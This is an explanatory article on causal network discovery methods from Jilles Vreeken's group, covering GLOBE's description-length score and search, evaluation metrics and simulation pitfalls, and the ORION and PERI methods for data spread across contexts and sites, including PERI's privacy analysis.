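# Causal network discovery in Jilles Vreeken's group: GLOBE, data over time and across sites, and hidden confounders

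## How a causal network can be learned from data without experiments

Causal discovery means working out from data which variables cause which, usually without an experiment. The standard way to establish a cause is still a randomised experiment, in which researchers assign a treatment by chance so that the treated and untreated groups do not otherwise differ on average. Many questions cannot be studied this way. Researchers cannot assign people to smoke for thirty years, and central banks will not set interest rates at random. Researchers must then rely on observational data, such as hospital records or river gauge readings, where correlations are easy to find but most have several possible causal explanations. Causal discovery uses general assumptions about how causes work to discard the explanations that do not fit.

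Jilles Vreeken, a computer scientist, leads the Exploratory Data Analysis group at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in St. Ingbert, Germany. The group says on its web page, CISPA's *Exploratory Data Analysis*, that it aims to discover "inherently interpretable, robustly reliable, causal models from observational data". One reason, according to its project summary, CISPA's *Regret-based Privacy-Preserving Federated Causal Discovery*, is that causal models are "the prime choice for their trustworthiness and explainability" in critical applications. Vreeken's main co-authors on this subject have been members of the group or worked alongside it. Osman Mian wrote his doctorate there on making causal discovery practical and now works at the Institute for AI in Medicine in Essen. David Kaltenpoth, a postdoc in the group, studies unmeasured common causes and biased samples. Sarah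 Mameche defended a thesis on causal learning under shifting distributions in July 2026, and Alexander Marx is now professor of causality at TU Dortmund. Michael Kamp, whom Mian (2024) thanks as "an unofficial second advisor" in *Practically Applicable Causal Discovery*, worked on the methods for data held at separate sites.

### Networks, equations and interventions

Suppose rain (A) raises a river (B), and the river floods cellars (C). The causal network is A → B → C. It is a directed graph without cycles (DAG), in which an arrow runs from each direct cause, called a parent, to its effect. Rain is a parent of the river level but only an ancestor of the flooding, because it causes the flooding through the river.

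Behind the arrows stand structural equations, one for each variable. Each equation computes a variable from its parents and a noise term, which covers everything else that moves the variable. Mian writes the general form as X := f(pa_X, N_X), where pa_X stands for the parents of X and N_X for the noise. With made-up numbers, the river could follow

A := N_A  
B := 2A + N_B  
C := B + N_C

The sign := marks an assignment, so the second line cannot be rearranged to compute rain from the river level. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. If engineers close a sluice and hold the river at level b, the second line becomes B := b and the arrow from A to B disappears. This affects the cellars but not the rain, so a high river is no longer evidence of rain, as it was before the intervention. A purely statistical model cannot predict that change, which is the main reason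 for wanting a causal network. Softer interventions replace a mechanism without fixing the variable's value, as when a hospital replaces a measuring device.

### What independence can settle

Data from an undisturbed system still contain evidence about the network. If we know the river level (B), yesterday's rain (A) doesn't improve a forecast of flooded cellars (C), so A and C are independent given B. A statistical test can detect this independence.

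But other networks imply the same thing. The chain A → B → C corresponds to the factorisation P(A)P(B | A)P(C | B). The reversed chain A ← B ← C gives P(C)P(B | C)P(A | B), and the fork A ← B → C gives P(B)P(A | B)P(C | B). By the definition of conditional probability, all three products equal P(A, B)P(B, C)/P(B). Any distribution that fits one of these networks therefore fits the other two, so more data will not help distinguish them.

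In the collider A → B ← C, A and C are independent but become dependent given B, the reverse of the pattern in the chains and the fork. For example, A and C could be the results of two separate coin tosses, and B the number of heads. Knowing one result doesn't help us predict the other, but if we also know there was exactly one head, we can work out the other result.

A Markov equivalence class is the set of all causal networks that imply the same independences. The two chains and the fork form one class, and the collider forms another by itself. Researchers represent a class with a partially directed network, in which an edge has an arrowhead only if it points the same way in every member of the class.

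Two older algorithms, PC and GES, return such a graph. PC, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses independence tests. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables and deletes an edge if the tests find that the pair is independent given some set of other variables. It then looks for colliders among the remaining edges, and directs further edges where the opposite direction would create a cycle or a collider that the tests did not find.

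GES (Greedy Equivalence Search) looks for the network with the best score, usually the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalizes every parameter. There are too many networks to score them all: three variables allow 25 DAGs and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. GES therefore starts from an empty network, adds whichever edge improves the score most until no addition helps, and then deletes edges in the same way. BIC is consistent, which means that with unlimited data the networks in the right equivalence class score best. But it gives every member of a class the same score, so GES, like PC, cannot tell them apart. For the river, both algorithms return A – B – C with no arrowheads.

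Even this rests on four assumptions. Acyclicity means that no variable is its own ancestor, which rules out feedback such as that between prices and demand. Mian points out that methods for time series can relax this assumption. Causal sufficiency means that no unmeasured variable causes two or more of the measured ones. Kaltenpoth (2024), in *Don't Confound Yourself*, calls this assumption "often both untestable and untenable in practice", and much of his work tries to do without it.

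The causal Markov condition states that a variable, given its parents, is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects. This follows from the structural equations if the noise terms are jointly independent. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the network implies. It fails when effects cancel. If heavy rain also triggers a floodgate that lowers the river by exactly as much as the rain raised it, rain and river level look unrelated although one causes the other. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation has probability zero if each mechanism is set independently of the others. This defence is weaker for systems such as thermostats, which people design to cancel effects. Near-cancellation can also cause a test on a modest sample to miss the dependence.

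Two variables on their own are the hardest case, because there is no third variable to form a collider. Suppose Y := X + N, where X and N are independent Gaussian variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Let M = X − Y/2. M and Y are uncorrelated and jointly Gaussian, so they are independent. This makes X := Y/2 + M, with Gaussian noise M of variance 1/2, an equally valid structural equation. It generates the same joint distribution, so the observations provide no evidence for one causal direction over the other.

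Non-Gaussian noise can break this tie. Let X and N be coin flips worth +1 or −1. M is still uncorrelated with Y but now depends on it, because M is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when Y is 0. The noise in the backward equation therefore depends on that equation's input, while the noise in the forward equation does not. LiNGAM uses this asymmetry to orient linear relations with non-Gaussian noise. A curved function with additive noise usually produces a similar asymmetry even when the noise is Gaussian, and Mian, Marx and Vreeken (2021) work with that case in *Discovering Fully Oriented Causal Networks*. Both approaches need an assumption about the form of the mechanism to determine the direction, in addition to the four assumptions above.

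### The shortest description

The joint distribution of two variables can be factored in two ways, P(X)P(Y | X) = P(Y)P(X | Y), and both are mathematically valid. Janzing and Schölkopf proposed in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008, journal version 2010) that the causal factorization should be the shorter one to write down. Most of the group's methods draw their extra assumption from this idea.

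Janzing and Schölkopf picture a source that emits values of X and a machine that turns each value into a value of Y. P(X) describes the source and P(Y | X) describes the machine. If the two were designed independently, their descriptions share no information, so the shortest way to describe the whole is to describe each separately. Describing the same data with P(Y) and P(X | Y) instead tends to include some information twice. They measure the length of a description by its Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

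One of their examples shows the overlap. X is a fair coin worth +1 or −1, and Y is μ + λX plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In the causal direction, P(X) takes almost no bits to describe, and P(Y | X) needs the three numbers μ, λ and σ. In the other direction, P(Y) is a curve with two humps, or one broad hump if they lie close together, and describing it already takes all three numbers. P(X | Y) is an S-shaped curve centred at μ, with steepness set by λ/σ². A separate description of that curve encodes μ and λ/σ² again, although both follow from the numbers already given. If each of these quantities took 20 bits, the causal description would take 60 bits and the backward one 100. The backward model also works only if P(X | Y) is matched to P(Y), because if the S-curve shifts slightly while the distribution of Y stays the same, the joint distribution no longer consists of two Gaussians.

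For any number of variables, the algorithmic Markov condition reads

K(P(X₁, …, Xₘ)) = Σⱼ K(P(Xⱼ | PAⱼ)),

where PAⱼ are the parents of Xⱼ and the equality holds up to an additive constant. A causal network is acceptable only if it satisfies this formula. A network with a larger sum on the right is out, even if it belongs to the same Markov equivalence class as the true one. If no DAG satisfies the formula, Janzing and Schölkopf reject them all and suspect a hidden common cause, selection bias or a cycle.

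The condition is a postulate, though Janzing and Schölkopf prove a related result for individual objects written as strings of bits. A Markov condition for strings follows if a short program computes each string from its parents and an extra input, and the extra inputs share no information. The proof depends entirely on the independence of these inputs, and for mechanisms they adopt independence as a first principle.

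Some systems seem to break the postulate. Evolution has fitted the eye to the light it receives, so a description of daylight and a description of the retina would have something in common. Janzing and Schölkopf would reply that this overlap has its own cause, in the process that shaped the mechanism. That is fair, but it means the postulate may mislead where design or selection has matched a mechanism to its input. The postulate is also hard to check directly. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) notes that nobody can ever determine a joint distribution completely, which makes it difficult to give the postulate empirical content.

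The condition doesn't identify the causal direction of a linear Gaussian pair either. With means of zero, describing the pair in either direction takes a variance, a slope and a noise variance, and for typical values neither description is shorter.

A more practical obstacle is that no program can compute K in general, since one would have to know which of the shorter candidate programs ever stop running. Upper bounds, on the other hand, are easy: any program that reproduces the data gives one. The minimum description length principle (MDL) turns this into a usable rule. One fixes a class of models, together with a code for writing down each model, and picks the model M that minimises

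L(M) + L(D | M),

the bits for the model plus the bits for the data D once the model is known. For a causal network, L(M) covers the arrows and the functions attached to them, and L(D | M) covers what those functions fail to predict. A Gaussian code for the prediction errors saves one bit per sample each time their standard deviation halves. With 1,000 samples, a parent that halves the error of its child saves 1,000 bits and easily pays for its own parameters, while an irrelevant parent costs its bits and saves almost none.

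The answer now depends on the model class. Two programs with true lengths of 100 and 110 bits might have upper bounds of 150 and 140, which would put them in the wrong order. With straight lines and Gaussian noise as the class, X → Y and Y → X generally have the same description length, apart from small differences in coding the parameters. If the class includes curves, one direction can have a shorter description. The choice of class is therefore a causal assumption. Mian and colleagues acknowledge that because MDL only bounds K from above, strict guarantees do not carry over from the algorithmic Markov condition, and each score, including the one in their own method GLOBE, needs a separate proof that it is consistent.

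### Measuring the distance from the true network

To test such a method, researchers generate data from a known network and compare that network with the learned one. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the pairs of variables whose edge is missing, superfluous or reversed in the learned network. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, argued that this count does not capture how well the learned network predicts the effects of interventions. Their structural intervention distance (SID) counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the learned network wrongly predicts how intervening on the first affects the second. They compute each effect by adjusting for the first variable's parents in the learned network.

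In the river example, if a method learns A ← B → C when the truth is A → B → C, one arrow is reversed, so the SHD is 1. The SID is 3 because the learned network implies three wrong predictions: that making it rain would not change the river, that it would not change the cellars, and that closing the sluice would change the rain. The network still correctly gives the effect of the river on the cellars, and correctly shows that the cellars affect neither the river nor the rain.

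Now suppose the method gets both arrows right but adds an unnecessary one from A to C. The SHD is again 1, but the SID is 0, because adjusting for an extra parent of this kind still gives correct predictions when data are plentiful. In a five-variable example from Peters and Bühlmann, a single reversed arrow makes 8 of the 20 possible predictions wrong, the most that one wrong edge can cause in a network of that size.

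SID also misses some errors. A network with an arrow between every pair of variables scores a perfect 0 as long as the arrows follow the true causal order, so it makes sense to report the two distances together. For a partially directed network, each member of the equivalence class has its own SID. Peters and Bühlmann therefore compute a lower and an upper bound, and later work such as *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) uses the same bounds. The bounds can be far apart. For the river, PC and GES correctly return the class A – B – C, but its SID ranges from 0 to 6, where 6 is the worst possible score for three variables.

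## GLOBE: learning a network in which every edge has a direction

For the river, PC and GES return A – B – C, without directions. GLOBE chooses one of the three networks in that class, so both edges get an arrowhead. To find the missing directions, Mian and colleagues assume that causes act through curved functions, and GLOBE chooses the network whose functions and prediction errors together take the fewest bits to describe. The method works on continuous variables and keeps the four assumptions described above, including causal sufficiency.

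### From curves to bits

In GLOBE's causal model, every variable is a sum of nonlinear functions of its parents plus noise:

Xᵢ := Σⱼ hⱼ(Sⱼ) + Nᵢ

Each Sⱼ is a subset of the parents of Xᵢ, so parents can interact. For example, rain raises a river more when the soil is already wet. The noise terms are Gaussian and independent of each other and of the parents.

GLOBE estimates the functions with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which the statistician Jerome Friedman published in 1991. The building block of MARS is the hinge max(0, x − b), which is zero up to a threshold b and then rises in a straight line. A sum of hinges bends at each threshold and can follow most curves, and a product of two hinges describes an interaction. GLOBE may also transform x first, with a polynomial up to degree four, an exponential or a reciprocal. GLOBE's name is partly a pun on EARTH, the public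 implementation of MARS.

The score then charges for everything in the network. For a variable with k parents out of m variables, GLOBE pays for the number k, log₂ m bits to name each parent, and the bits for the function: how many hinges it has, which parents and transformations they use, and their parameters. A parameter of 0.037, written to the precision p = 2, costs about 21 bits. Finally, n samples of the prediction error, with variance σ², cost

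n/2 · (1/ln 2 + log₂ 2πσ²) bits.

Suppose we have 1,000 samples of X and Y, both standardised to mean 0 and variance 1. The best curve for Y given X leaves a residual variance of 0.04, the best curve for X given Y leaves 0.10, and the two curves cost the same. Whichever variable has no parent keeps its variance of 1 and takes about 2,047 bits. The other variable takes the same 2,047 bits plus 500 · log₂ σ², which is −2,322 for Y and −1,661 for X. That makes X → Y about 661 bits cheaper. (The total for Y is negative because the formula uses a probability density. Fixing the number of decimals in the data would add the same amount to every network.)

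If the fitted functions were straight lines, the two directions would score equally, because a correlation of ρ leaves a residual variance of 1 − ρ² in both.

The same formula shows how strong a cause must be before GLOBE adds it. If an edge takes 60 bits to encode, a parent has to explain about 8% of its child's variance when n is 1,000 and about 56% when n is 100, so GLOBE will miss weak causes in small samples.

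### Building the network edge by edge

Like GES, GLOBE builds its network greedily. It first computes the gain, in bits, from adding an arrow in each direction between every pair of variables. It then ranks the arrows by the difference between the two gains. If each curve in the example takes 60 bits to encode, the gains are 2,262 and 1,601 bits, and X → Y enters the queue with a value of 661. The edges with the clearest direction therefore come first, even if other pairs depend on each other more strongly.

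The forward search takes arrows from the top of the queue and skips any that would close a cycle. Adding a parent to a variable changes how much the remaining candidate parents can still explain about that variable, so GLOBE recomputes their values.

An early arrow may point the wrong way because GLOBE added it before finding the other parents. Suppose rain and snowmelt both feed a river, and GLOBE has begun with river → snowmelt. Once it adds rain → river, snowmelt may explain much of the variation in the river that rain does not. After each addition, GLOBE checks whether reversing any arrow out of the child, in this case the river, would lower the total description length. If reversing river → snowmelt would lower it, GLOBE deletes that arrow and puts the pair back in the queue.

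GLOBE also ignores gains that could easily be due to chance. If the simpler network were true, the probability of a gain of k bits or more would be at most 2⁻ᵏ, so a gain of 7 bits is enough at the 1% level. GLOBE applies this test to the edge but not to its direction. An edge can have a gain of hundreds of bits even when its direction was chosen on a difference of one bit. In the linear Gaussian case, GLOBE still draws an arrow even though the data contain no evidence for either direction. The finished network alone doesn't distinguish such an arrow from one supported by 661 bits.

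In the backward search, GLOBE goes through the variables with two or more parents, tries dropping each parent in turn, and makes the removal that saves the most bits. It repeats this until no removal helps.

### What the proofs cover

Mian and colleagues prove that their score behaves like BIC as the sample grows, provided the number of hinges grows no faster than log n and the precision of the parameters stays fixed. BIC is consistent, so they conclude that the best-scoring network lies in the right Markov equivalence class. The argument is a little loose because it only bounds the penalty for model complexity from above. BIC's consistency also requires that penalty to keep growing with n, but a curve with a fixed number of hinges takes the same number of bits at any sample size. Superfluous edges could therefore remain in the limit, although a penalty of tens of bits makes them rare.

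Directing the remaining edges takes stronger assumptions, which come from earlier work on pairs of variables. Marx and Vreeken (2019), in *Identifiability of Cause and Effect using Regularized Regression*, choose the direction with the better regression score. Their identifiability proof requires Y := f(X) + αN with f nonlinear and α close to zero, so that Y is nearly a deterministic function of X. It also requires that the causal function have no more parameters than the reverse one.

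A small example shows why this can work. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let f have slope 1/2 in the lower half and slope 3/2 in the upper half. Predicting Y from X leaves an error variance of α². When we predict X from Y, the error is the error in Y divided by the slope. Its variance is 4α² in the lower half and 0.44α² in the upper half, or 2.2α² on average, because the flat stretch raises the variance more than the steep stretch lowers it. After standardising both variables, the backward error variance is 2.4 times the forward one. With 1,000 samples, X → Y therefore needs about 620 fewer bits, however small the noise. The calculation no longer applies when the noise is large enough to blur the inverse curve.

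Mian adds that the guarantee also holds for functions with no inverse. For example, if Y is X², Y determines the size of X but not its sign, so regressing X on Y loses information that regressing Y on X keeps.

Outside these conditions, the direction with the shorter code can be the wrong one. An example is the case Janzing and Schölkopf used to motivate their postulate, in which X is +1 or −1 and causes Y, which equals μ + λX plus Gaussian noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of λ/2, the line from X to Y leaves a residual variance of 0.20 after standardising, while the S-shaped curve from Y to X leaves about 0.07. With 1,000 samples, the residual code is roughly 770 bits shorter for Y → X, far more than the bits needed to encode the S-curve's extra parameters.

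GLOBE is meant for continuous variables, but replacing the coin with a continuous variable whose distribution has two narrow humps gives nearly the same figures. The error arises because GLOBE encodes any variable without parents as if it were Gaussian. It therefore misses the overlap that Janzing and Schölkopf pointed out between the two humps of Y and the S-curve.

*Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) presents a method for pairs that tries to fix this weakness. It lists a better estimate of L(X), the description length of the cause, among its key contributions. It reports leading results on the Tübingen benchmark, a collection of real pairs whose causal direction is known. The comparison is with other MDL methods for pairs, so it does not test GLOBE's performance on networks.

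Both of GLOBE's guarantees apply to the best-scoring network among all possible ones, which its greedy search may never find. Mian reports individual runs that got stuck in a local optimum after a single wrong edge early on. Nazaret and Blei (2025), in *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, found that GES can also get stuck in local optima on finite data, especially in denser graphs. However, GES's greedy search is proven to succeed with unlimited data, while there is no such proof for GLOBE's.

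### How well it did

Mian and colleagues compared GLOBE with LiNGAM, RESIT, GGES and PC-HSIC. RESIT fits nonlinear functions and tests whether the residuals are independent of the causes. GGES is a version of GES with a more flexible, kernel-based regression, and PC-HSIC is PC with an independence test that can detect nonlinear dependence.

The simplest experiment used ten independent Gaussian variables, so every reported edge was an error. GLOBE reported none in 100 runs. GGES reported at least one in 10% of runs, LiNGAM in 38%, RESIT in 42% and PC-HSIC in half. The Gaussian data violated LiNGAM's assumptions. GLOBE's result puts its true rate of runs with a false edge below about 3%, as one would expect from a method that penalizes each edge by tens of bits. The experiment doesn't measure how many real edges that penalty excludes.

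The main simulation used a fixed network of eleven variables with new functions in each run. Normalised SID, where lower is better, came out as follows:

| Method | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBE | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| RESIT | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| LiNGAM | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GGES | 0.18–0.48 | 0.17–0.48 | 0.18–0.49 |
| PC-HSIC | 0.28–0.54 | 0.20–0.54 | 0.19–0.54 |

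GLOBE clearly beats the two other methods that direct every edge. GGES and PC-HSIC each return an equivalence class of networks, so each has a range of scores, and GLOBE's score is nearer the good end of both ranges. The extra edge directions GLOBE infers are therefore of some use, although the best network in GGES's class would have scored better.

With twenty times more data, GLOBE's SID fell only from 0.28 to 0.26. If SID was divided by the 110 ordered pairs, about 29 predictions per network were still wrong. Sampling error is unlikely to explain that, so the search and the assumptions are more likely causes. The generating functions were powers, sums of powers and products of powers, which also suits a method with polynomials in its library.

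Mian and colleagues also tested GLOBE on more realistic data from REGED (resimulated gene expression dataset), using networks of 5, 15 and 500 genes with 1,000 samples each. REGED's makers fitted a model to measurements from lung tumours and then generated artificial data from it, which is why Mian later called the 500-gene version "pseudo-real-world". GLOBE came closest to the true network on 5 and 15 genes. On 500 genes it took three days on a four-core laptop and reached a normalised SID of 0.1 and a normalised SHD of 0.01. GGES had not finished after a month, and the other three methods crashed. FastGES, a version of GES built for very large networks, would have been the natural comparison here, but Mian and colleagues had left it out because it did significantly worse elsewhere.

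The paper does not state how it normalised the SHD of 0.01. The score would mean almost no mistakes if the divisor is the number of true edges, but about 1,250 mistakes if it is the 124,750 pairs of genes.

Another result in the same paper suggests that the division was by pairs. GLOBE scored 0.32 on the Sachs data, a set of protein measurements that violates its assumptions because it is discretised and includes interventions. The usual reference network for these data has 17 edges among 11 proteins. If the number of mistakes was divided by the 17 edges, GLOBE made about five, which is hard to reconcile with an SID of 0.76 and with the paper's statement that all methods struggled. If it was divided by the 55 pairs, GLOBE made about 18, one more than an empty network would.

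If the same holds for REGED, GLOBE's SHD on 500 genes is better than an empty network's only if the true network has more than about 1,250 edges, or 2.5 per gene. The paper reports neither the number of true edges nor the score of an empty network. The run is therefore only weak evidence that GLOBE gets the network right, though it is good evidence that GLOBE can handle 500 genes.

The one case study without a known answer concerns house prices in the Sindian district of Taiwan. GLOBE found that a property's coordinates determine its distance to the nearest station, and that latitude determines the number of shops nearby. It also linked price to the age of the house, the number of shops and latitude, but it drew the last arrow from price to latitude, which is plainly wrong because a house's price cannot change its location.

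### Simulations that give away the causal order

A method can do well on simulated networks for reasons that have little to do with causal discovery. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) point out that in typical simulations each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise, so variance grows along the arrows. They define varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from lower to higher variance. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that sorting by variance recovers the causal order. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones. A baseline that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on its predecessors matched two prominent algorithms, NOTEARS and GOLEM. On standardised data, both algorithms failed to recover the true network.

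GLOBE does not rely on this particular shortcut. Mian and colleagues standardised their simulated data, which brings varsortability down to 0.5. Even on raw data, multiplying a variable by c adds n · log₂ c bits to its residual code in every network, so rescaling does not change how the networks compare.

Standardising leaves another pattern in place, because rescaling does not change correlations. In a chain where each variable equals its parent plus noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the correlation between neighbours rises from 0.71 for the first pair to 0.82 for the second and 0.95 for the ninth. Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, used this pattern to define R²-sortability, which measures how well the causal order agrees with a ranking of the variables by the share of their variance that all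 the others can explain. They found high values in common simulation settings, and sorting by R² matched or beat established algorithms.

Relations far down a simulated chain become almost deterministic, and GLOBE needs almost deterministic relations to direct an edge. Simulated networks may therefore meet its low-noise condition more often than real ones do. It is unknown whether this explains any of GLOBE's lead, because its paper appeared two years before the measure. Running the R² baseline on the same data would be an easy way to find out.

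Better simulators exist, but none is perfect. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) simulates data by rescaling each variable before its children use it, which largely removes the R² pattern. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) finds that in denser graphs the same procedure tends to produce the opposite pattern, with R² falling along the arrows. The original problem also persists. The raw data in *Composable Causality* (2026), a new time-series benchmark, have an average varsortability of 0.93. Sorting by variance reaches an F₁ score of 0.93 on these data (1 is perfect), compared with 0.99 for a real discovery method.

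Tests on real data would be more informative, but the true network is rarely known. Reisach and colleagues measured a varsortability of only 0.57 on the Sachs data, and the level of R²-sortability in real data is an open question. Schkoda and colleagues (2025) proposed a check that doesn't require knowing the true network. They run an algorithm once without variable X and once without variable Y, use the two learned networks to predict how X and Y depend on each other, and compare the prediction with the data. In their simulations, algorithms that predicted better also tended to learn better networks. GLOBE would be a good candidate for this check, since no outside group appears to have published a test of GLOBE on networks.

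### Successors

*Information-Theoretic Causal Discovery in Topological Order* (Xu, Mameche and Vreeken, 2025) addresses several of these limits. Its method, TOPIC, replaces the edge-by-edge search with one that first orders the variables so that causes come before effects. Once the order is fixed, cycles cannot arise and no edges need reversing. Xu and colleagues note that earlier information-theoretic work left open how to provably identify causal graphs, and they prove that TOPIC's framework can do so for continuous data from one or more sources. An order-based search still depends on placing the early variables correctly.

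Another option is to repair GES. Its efficient version moves between equivalence classes and relies on every network in a class having the same score. A score like GLOBE's is designed to differ within a class, because those differences determine the direction of the remaining edges. *Efficient Greedy Equivalence Search for Non-Score-Equivalent Criteria using Sampling*, a 2025 workshop paper that Mian co-wrote, shows that efficient GES can fail with such scores. It proposes SGES, which draws sample networks from the current class at each step and scores each possible change on them. In the first experiments, SGES produced more accurate networks than GES, but the computation it needs grows with the number of samples.

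Julius Kamp's 2024 bachelor thesis addressed discrete data, which GLOBE cannot handle. According to CISPA, his algorithm Polyhedron also adds edges greedily and then removes some, gives the right answer under stated conditions, and outperforms established methods in most settings. Mian also worked on cause-effect pairs in which the size of the noise varies. GLOBE describes such noise poorly because it uses a single residual variance.

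The newest related method, TabOrder, is a foundation model for tables, a large network trained in advance on many datasets. Sascha Xu and Sarah Mameche are presenting it at NeurIPS 2026. CISPA describes it as learning a causal order and predicting each variable only from its causes, which is meant to keep the predictions valid when someone intervenes.

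## Learning from data held at separate sites or arriving over time

GLOBE needs a single dataset in which every row comes from the same mechanisms. Real data often come in pieces, from several hospitals or month after month, and pooling them can either reveal a causal relation or hide it. *Learning Causal Networks from Episodic Data* (Mian, Mameche and Vreeken, 2024) illustrates both with temperature and ozone. In measurements from Switzerland, higher temperatures cause ozone to rise roughly linearly. The two appear uncorrelated in the winter data alone, and the relation becomes visible only when the summer data are added. Adding data from a much hotter region would instead obscure the relation, because ozone stops rising with temperature at extreme temperatures and the pooled data would mix two different relations.

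Each month's batch of data is an episode. Switzerland and the hot region are separate contexts, which are settings with their own causal mechanisms. A winter episode has selection bias because temperature affects which days are in the sample. Episodes should therefore be grouped by context rather than season, but the data come without labels for either.

Pooling can also create a correlation that is absent at every site. Suppose two variables are independent within each of two hospitals and have variance 1, but both average 0 in the first hospital and 2 in the second. With equal numbers of patients, the two variables have a correlation of 0.5 in the pooled data.

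### One network for several contexts

ORION, which Mian, Kamp and Vreeken introduced in *Information-Theoretic Causal Discovery and Intervention Detection over Multiple Environments* (2023), extends GLOBE's score to several datasets. The score counts the bits needed to encode one shared network, plus the bits for each site's own functions and its departures from that network. If an arrow saves too few bits at one site, ORION leaves it out there and records an intervention on the variable it points to. It could therefore record an intervention at a hospital with a faulty diagnostic device, but also at one with too few patients to reveal a weak effect. The shared network is the union of the local ones. This only works if interventions remove arrows and never add them, and if each variable is free of intervention at one or more sites. Like GLOBE, ORION needs low noise to direct every edge.

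In simulations with ten variables and three to nine sites, ORION's normalised SID was between 0.42 and 0.45, against 0.52 to 0.58 for a version of LiNGAM that handles several datasets. ORION did clearly better, but if SID was normalised by dividing by the 90 ordered pairs of variables, it still got roughly 40 predictions per network wrong. In a separate test of finding the intervened variables, ORION's average F₁ score was 0.63, about twice LiNGAM's.

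### PERI: sharing regrets instead of data

ORION needs all the data in one place, which privacy rules often forbid. Sharing fitted models instead isn't safe either, since attackers can sometimes reconstruct data from a model's parameters. In PERI, the method that Mian, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2023) present in *Nothing but Regrets*, sites share only their regrets. The regret of site i for a proposed network G is

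Rᵢ(G) = L(Dᵢ; G) − L(Dᵢ; Gᵢ),

where Dᵢ is the site's data, Gᵢ is the best network the site found for itself, and L is the score in bits. It measures how many extra bits the site needs if it has to use G. The search for a shared network then goes as follows:

1. Each site runs GES on its own data and keeps the resulting network to itself.
2. The server sends every site an empty network. Each site computes its regret for every way of adding one edge and returns the list of numbers.
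3. For each candidate, the server finds the largest regret at any site. It adopts the candidate whose largest regret is smallest.
4. The server sends out the new network and repeats the process until no added edge lowers the worst regret. It then removes edges in the same way.

Suppose three hospitals return regrets of 2, 3 and 40 bits for one network and 18, 19 and 20 for another. The first network has the smaller sum, 45 against 57, but PERI chooses the second because its worst regret is 20 bits, while the first network's is 40.

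Plain MDL would choose the first network, which saves 12 bits overall, because the sum of the regrets differs from the total description length of all the hospitals' data only by a constant. PERI uses 12 more bits so that no hospital ends up with a network that fits its data badly. Its rule also gives large sites more weight, because the regret for a missing arrow grows with the number of patients. A site with corrupted data can have the same outsized influence.

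Mian proves that the server finds the right Markov equivalence class if every site has unlimited data and uses a consistent score. If only one site's data grow, the network still contains every true edge but may also contain superfluous ones. A score rules these out if its penalty per parameter grows with the sample size, as BIC's does. Mian counts GLOBE's score among those with such a penalty, even though its penalty for a given curve is fixed.

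The usual theory of GES also doesn't cover this score. It applies to scores that are sums of one term per variable, and although each site's regret is such a sum, the maximum over sites isn't. With plenty of data at every site, this should do little harm, because adding an edge that the data require lowers the regret at every site and therefore the maximum.

Since GES searches over equivalence classes, PERI returns a partially directed network. Even if many stations measured rain, river level and flooding, PERI would return rain – river level – flooding without arrowheads.

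### How private the regrets are

Sharing regrets reveals less than sharing data or models, but an attacker who sees one site's regrets could in principle search for the network that minimises them and so learn the site's own network. PERI can therefore add random noise to each regret to achieve differential privacy. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection.

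The noise comes from a Laplace distribution with scale Q/ε, where Q is the most that one record can change a regret. To bound Q, Mian assumes that the model gives every possible record a probability density of at least r, that the parameters have size at most M, and that one record moves them by at most 2M/n. A Gaussian model meets the first condition only if the data stay within a fixed range. Mian's bound for large samples was (4M + 1)|log r|. *Regret-Based Federated Causal Discovery with Unknown Interventions* (Baldo and Assaad, 2025) corrected a small mistake in the proof, which raises the bound to (4M + 2)|log r|.

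In Mian's tests with 100 sites, accuracy hardly changed with noise up to a scale of 1, or up to 10 with GLOBE's score. Whether that is enough noise to protect privacy depends on Q. With M = 1 and r = 0.001, the corrected bound is about 41, so a scale of 10 gives an ε of about 4. One record could then change the probability of an answer by a factor of about 60, which is weak protection. The true sensitivity may be far below the bound, but the privacy guarantee can rely only on a bound that has been proven.

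Each site also sends many regrets. With eight variables there are 28 possible first edges, so a site sends 28 regrets in the first round alone. Under the basic rule for repeated releases, the privacy losses from these regrets add up. The noise in the proof is based on the sensitivity of a single regret, so a whole run protects each record less than the stated ε suggests.

### How well PERI did

*Regret-based Federated Causal Discovery* (Mian, Kaltenpoth and Kamp, 2022) describes a forerunner of PERI that used the same worst-regret rule but searched over fully directed networks, keeping the best few at each step. PERI could finish a network of 15 variables within 24 hours, which the forerunner could not. With GLOBE's score, PERI also had the best overall SHD and F₁ in simulations with three to nine sites and 5,000 samples per site.

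PERI also needed little communication, averaging 15 rounds with GLOBE's score on a standard eight-variable network with 100 sites. NOTEARS-ADMM, a competing method that sends model parameters, always ran to its limit of 176 rounds. In practice, Mian runs PERI twice, because GES can get stuck when a site has a small sample. The second run replaces each site's own network with the result of the first.

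For a more realistic test, Mian divided the REGED gene data among nine sites with 2,000 samples each. The Sachs protein data already come from nine experimental settings. The SHD, here not normalised, came out as follows:

| Method | REGED, 5 genes | REGED, 15 genes | Sachs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERI with GLOBE's score | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| PERI with BIC | 1 | 25 | 18 |
| LiNGAM for several datasets | 4 | 26 | 17 |
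| NOTEARS-ADMM | 6 | 23 | 23 |
| GES, union of local networks | 2 | 55 | 25 |

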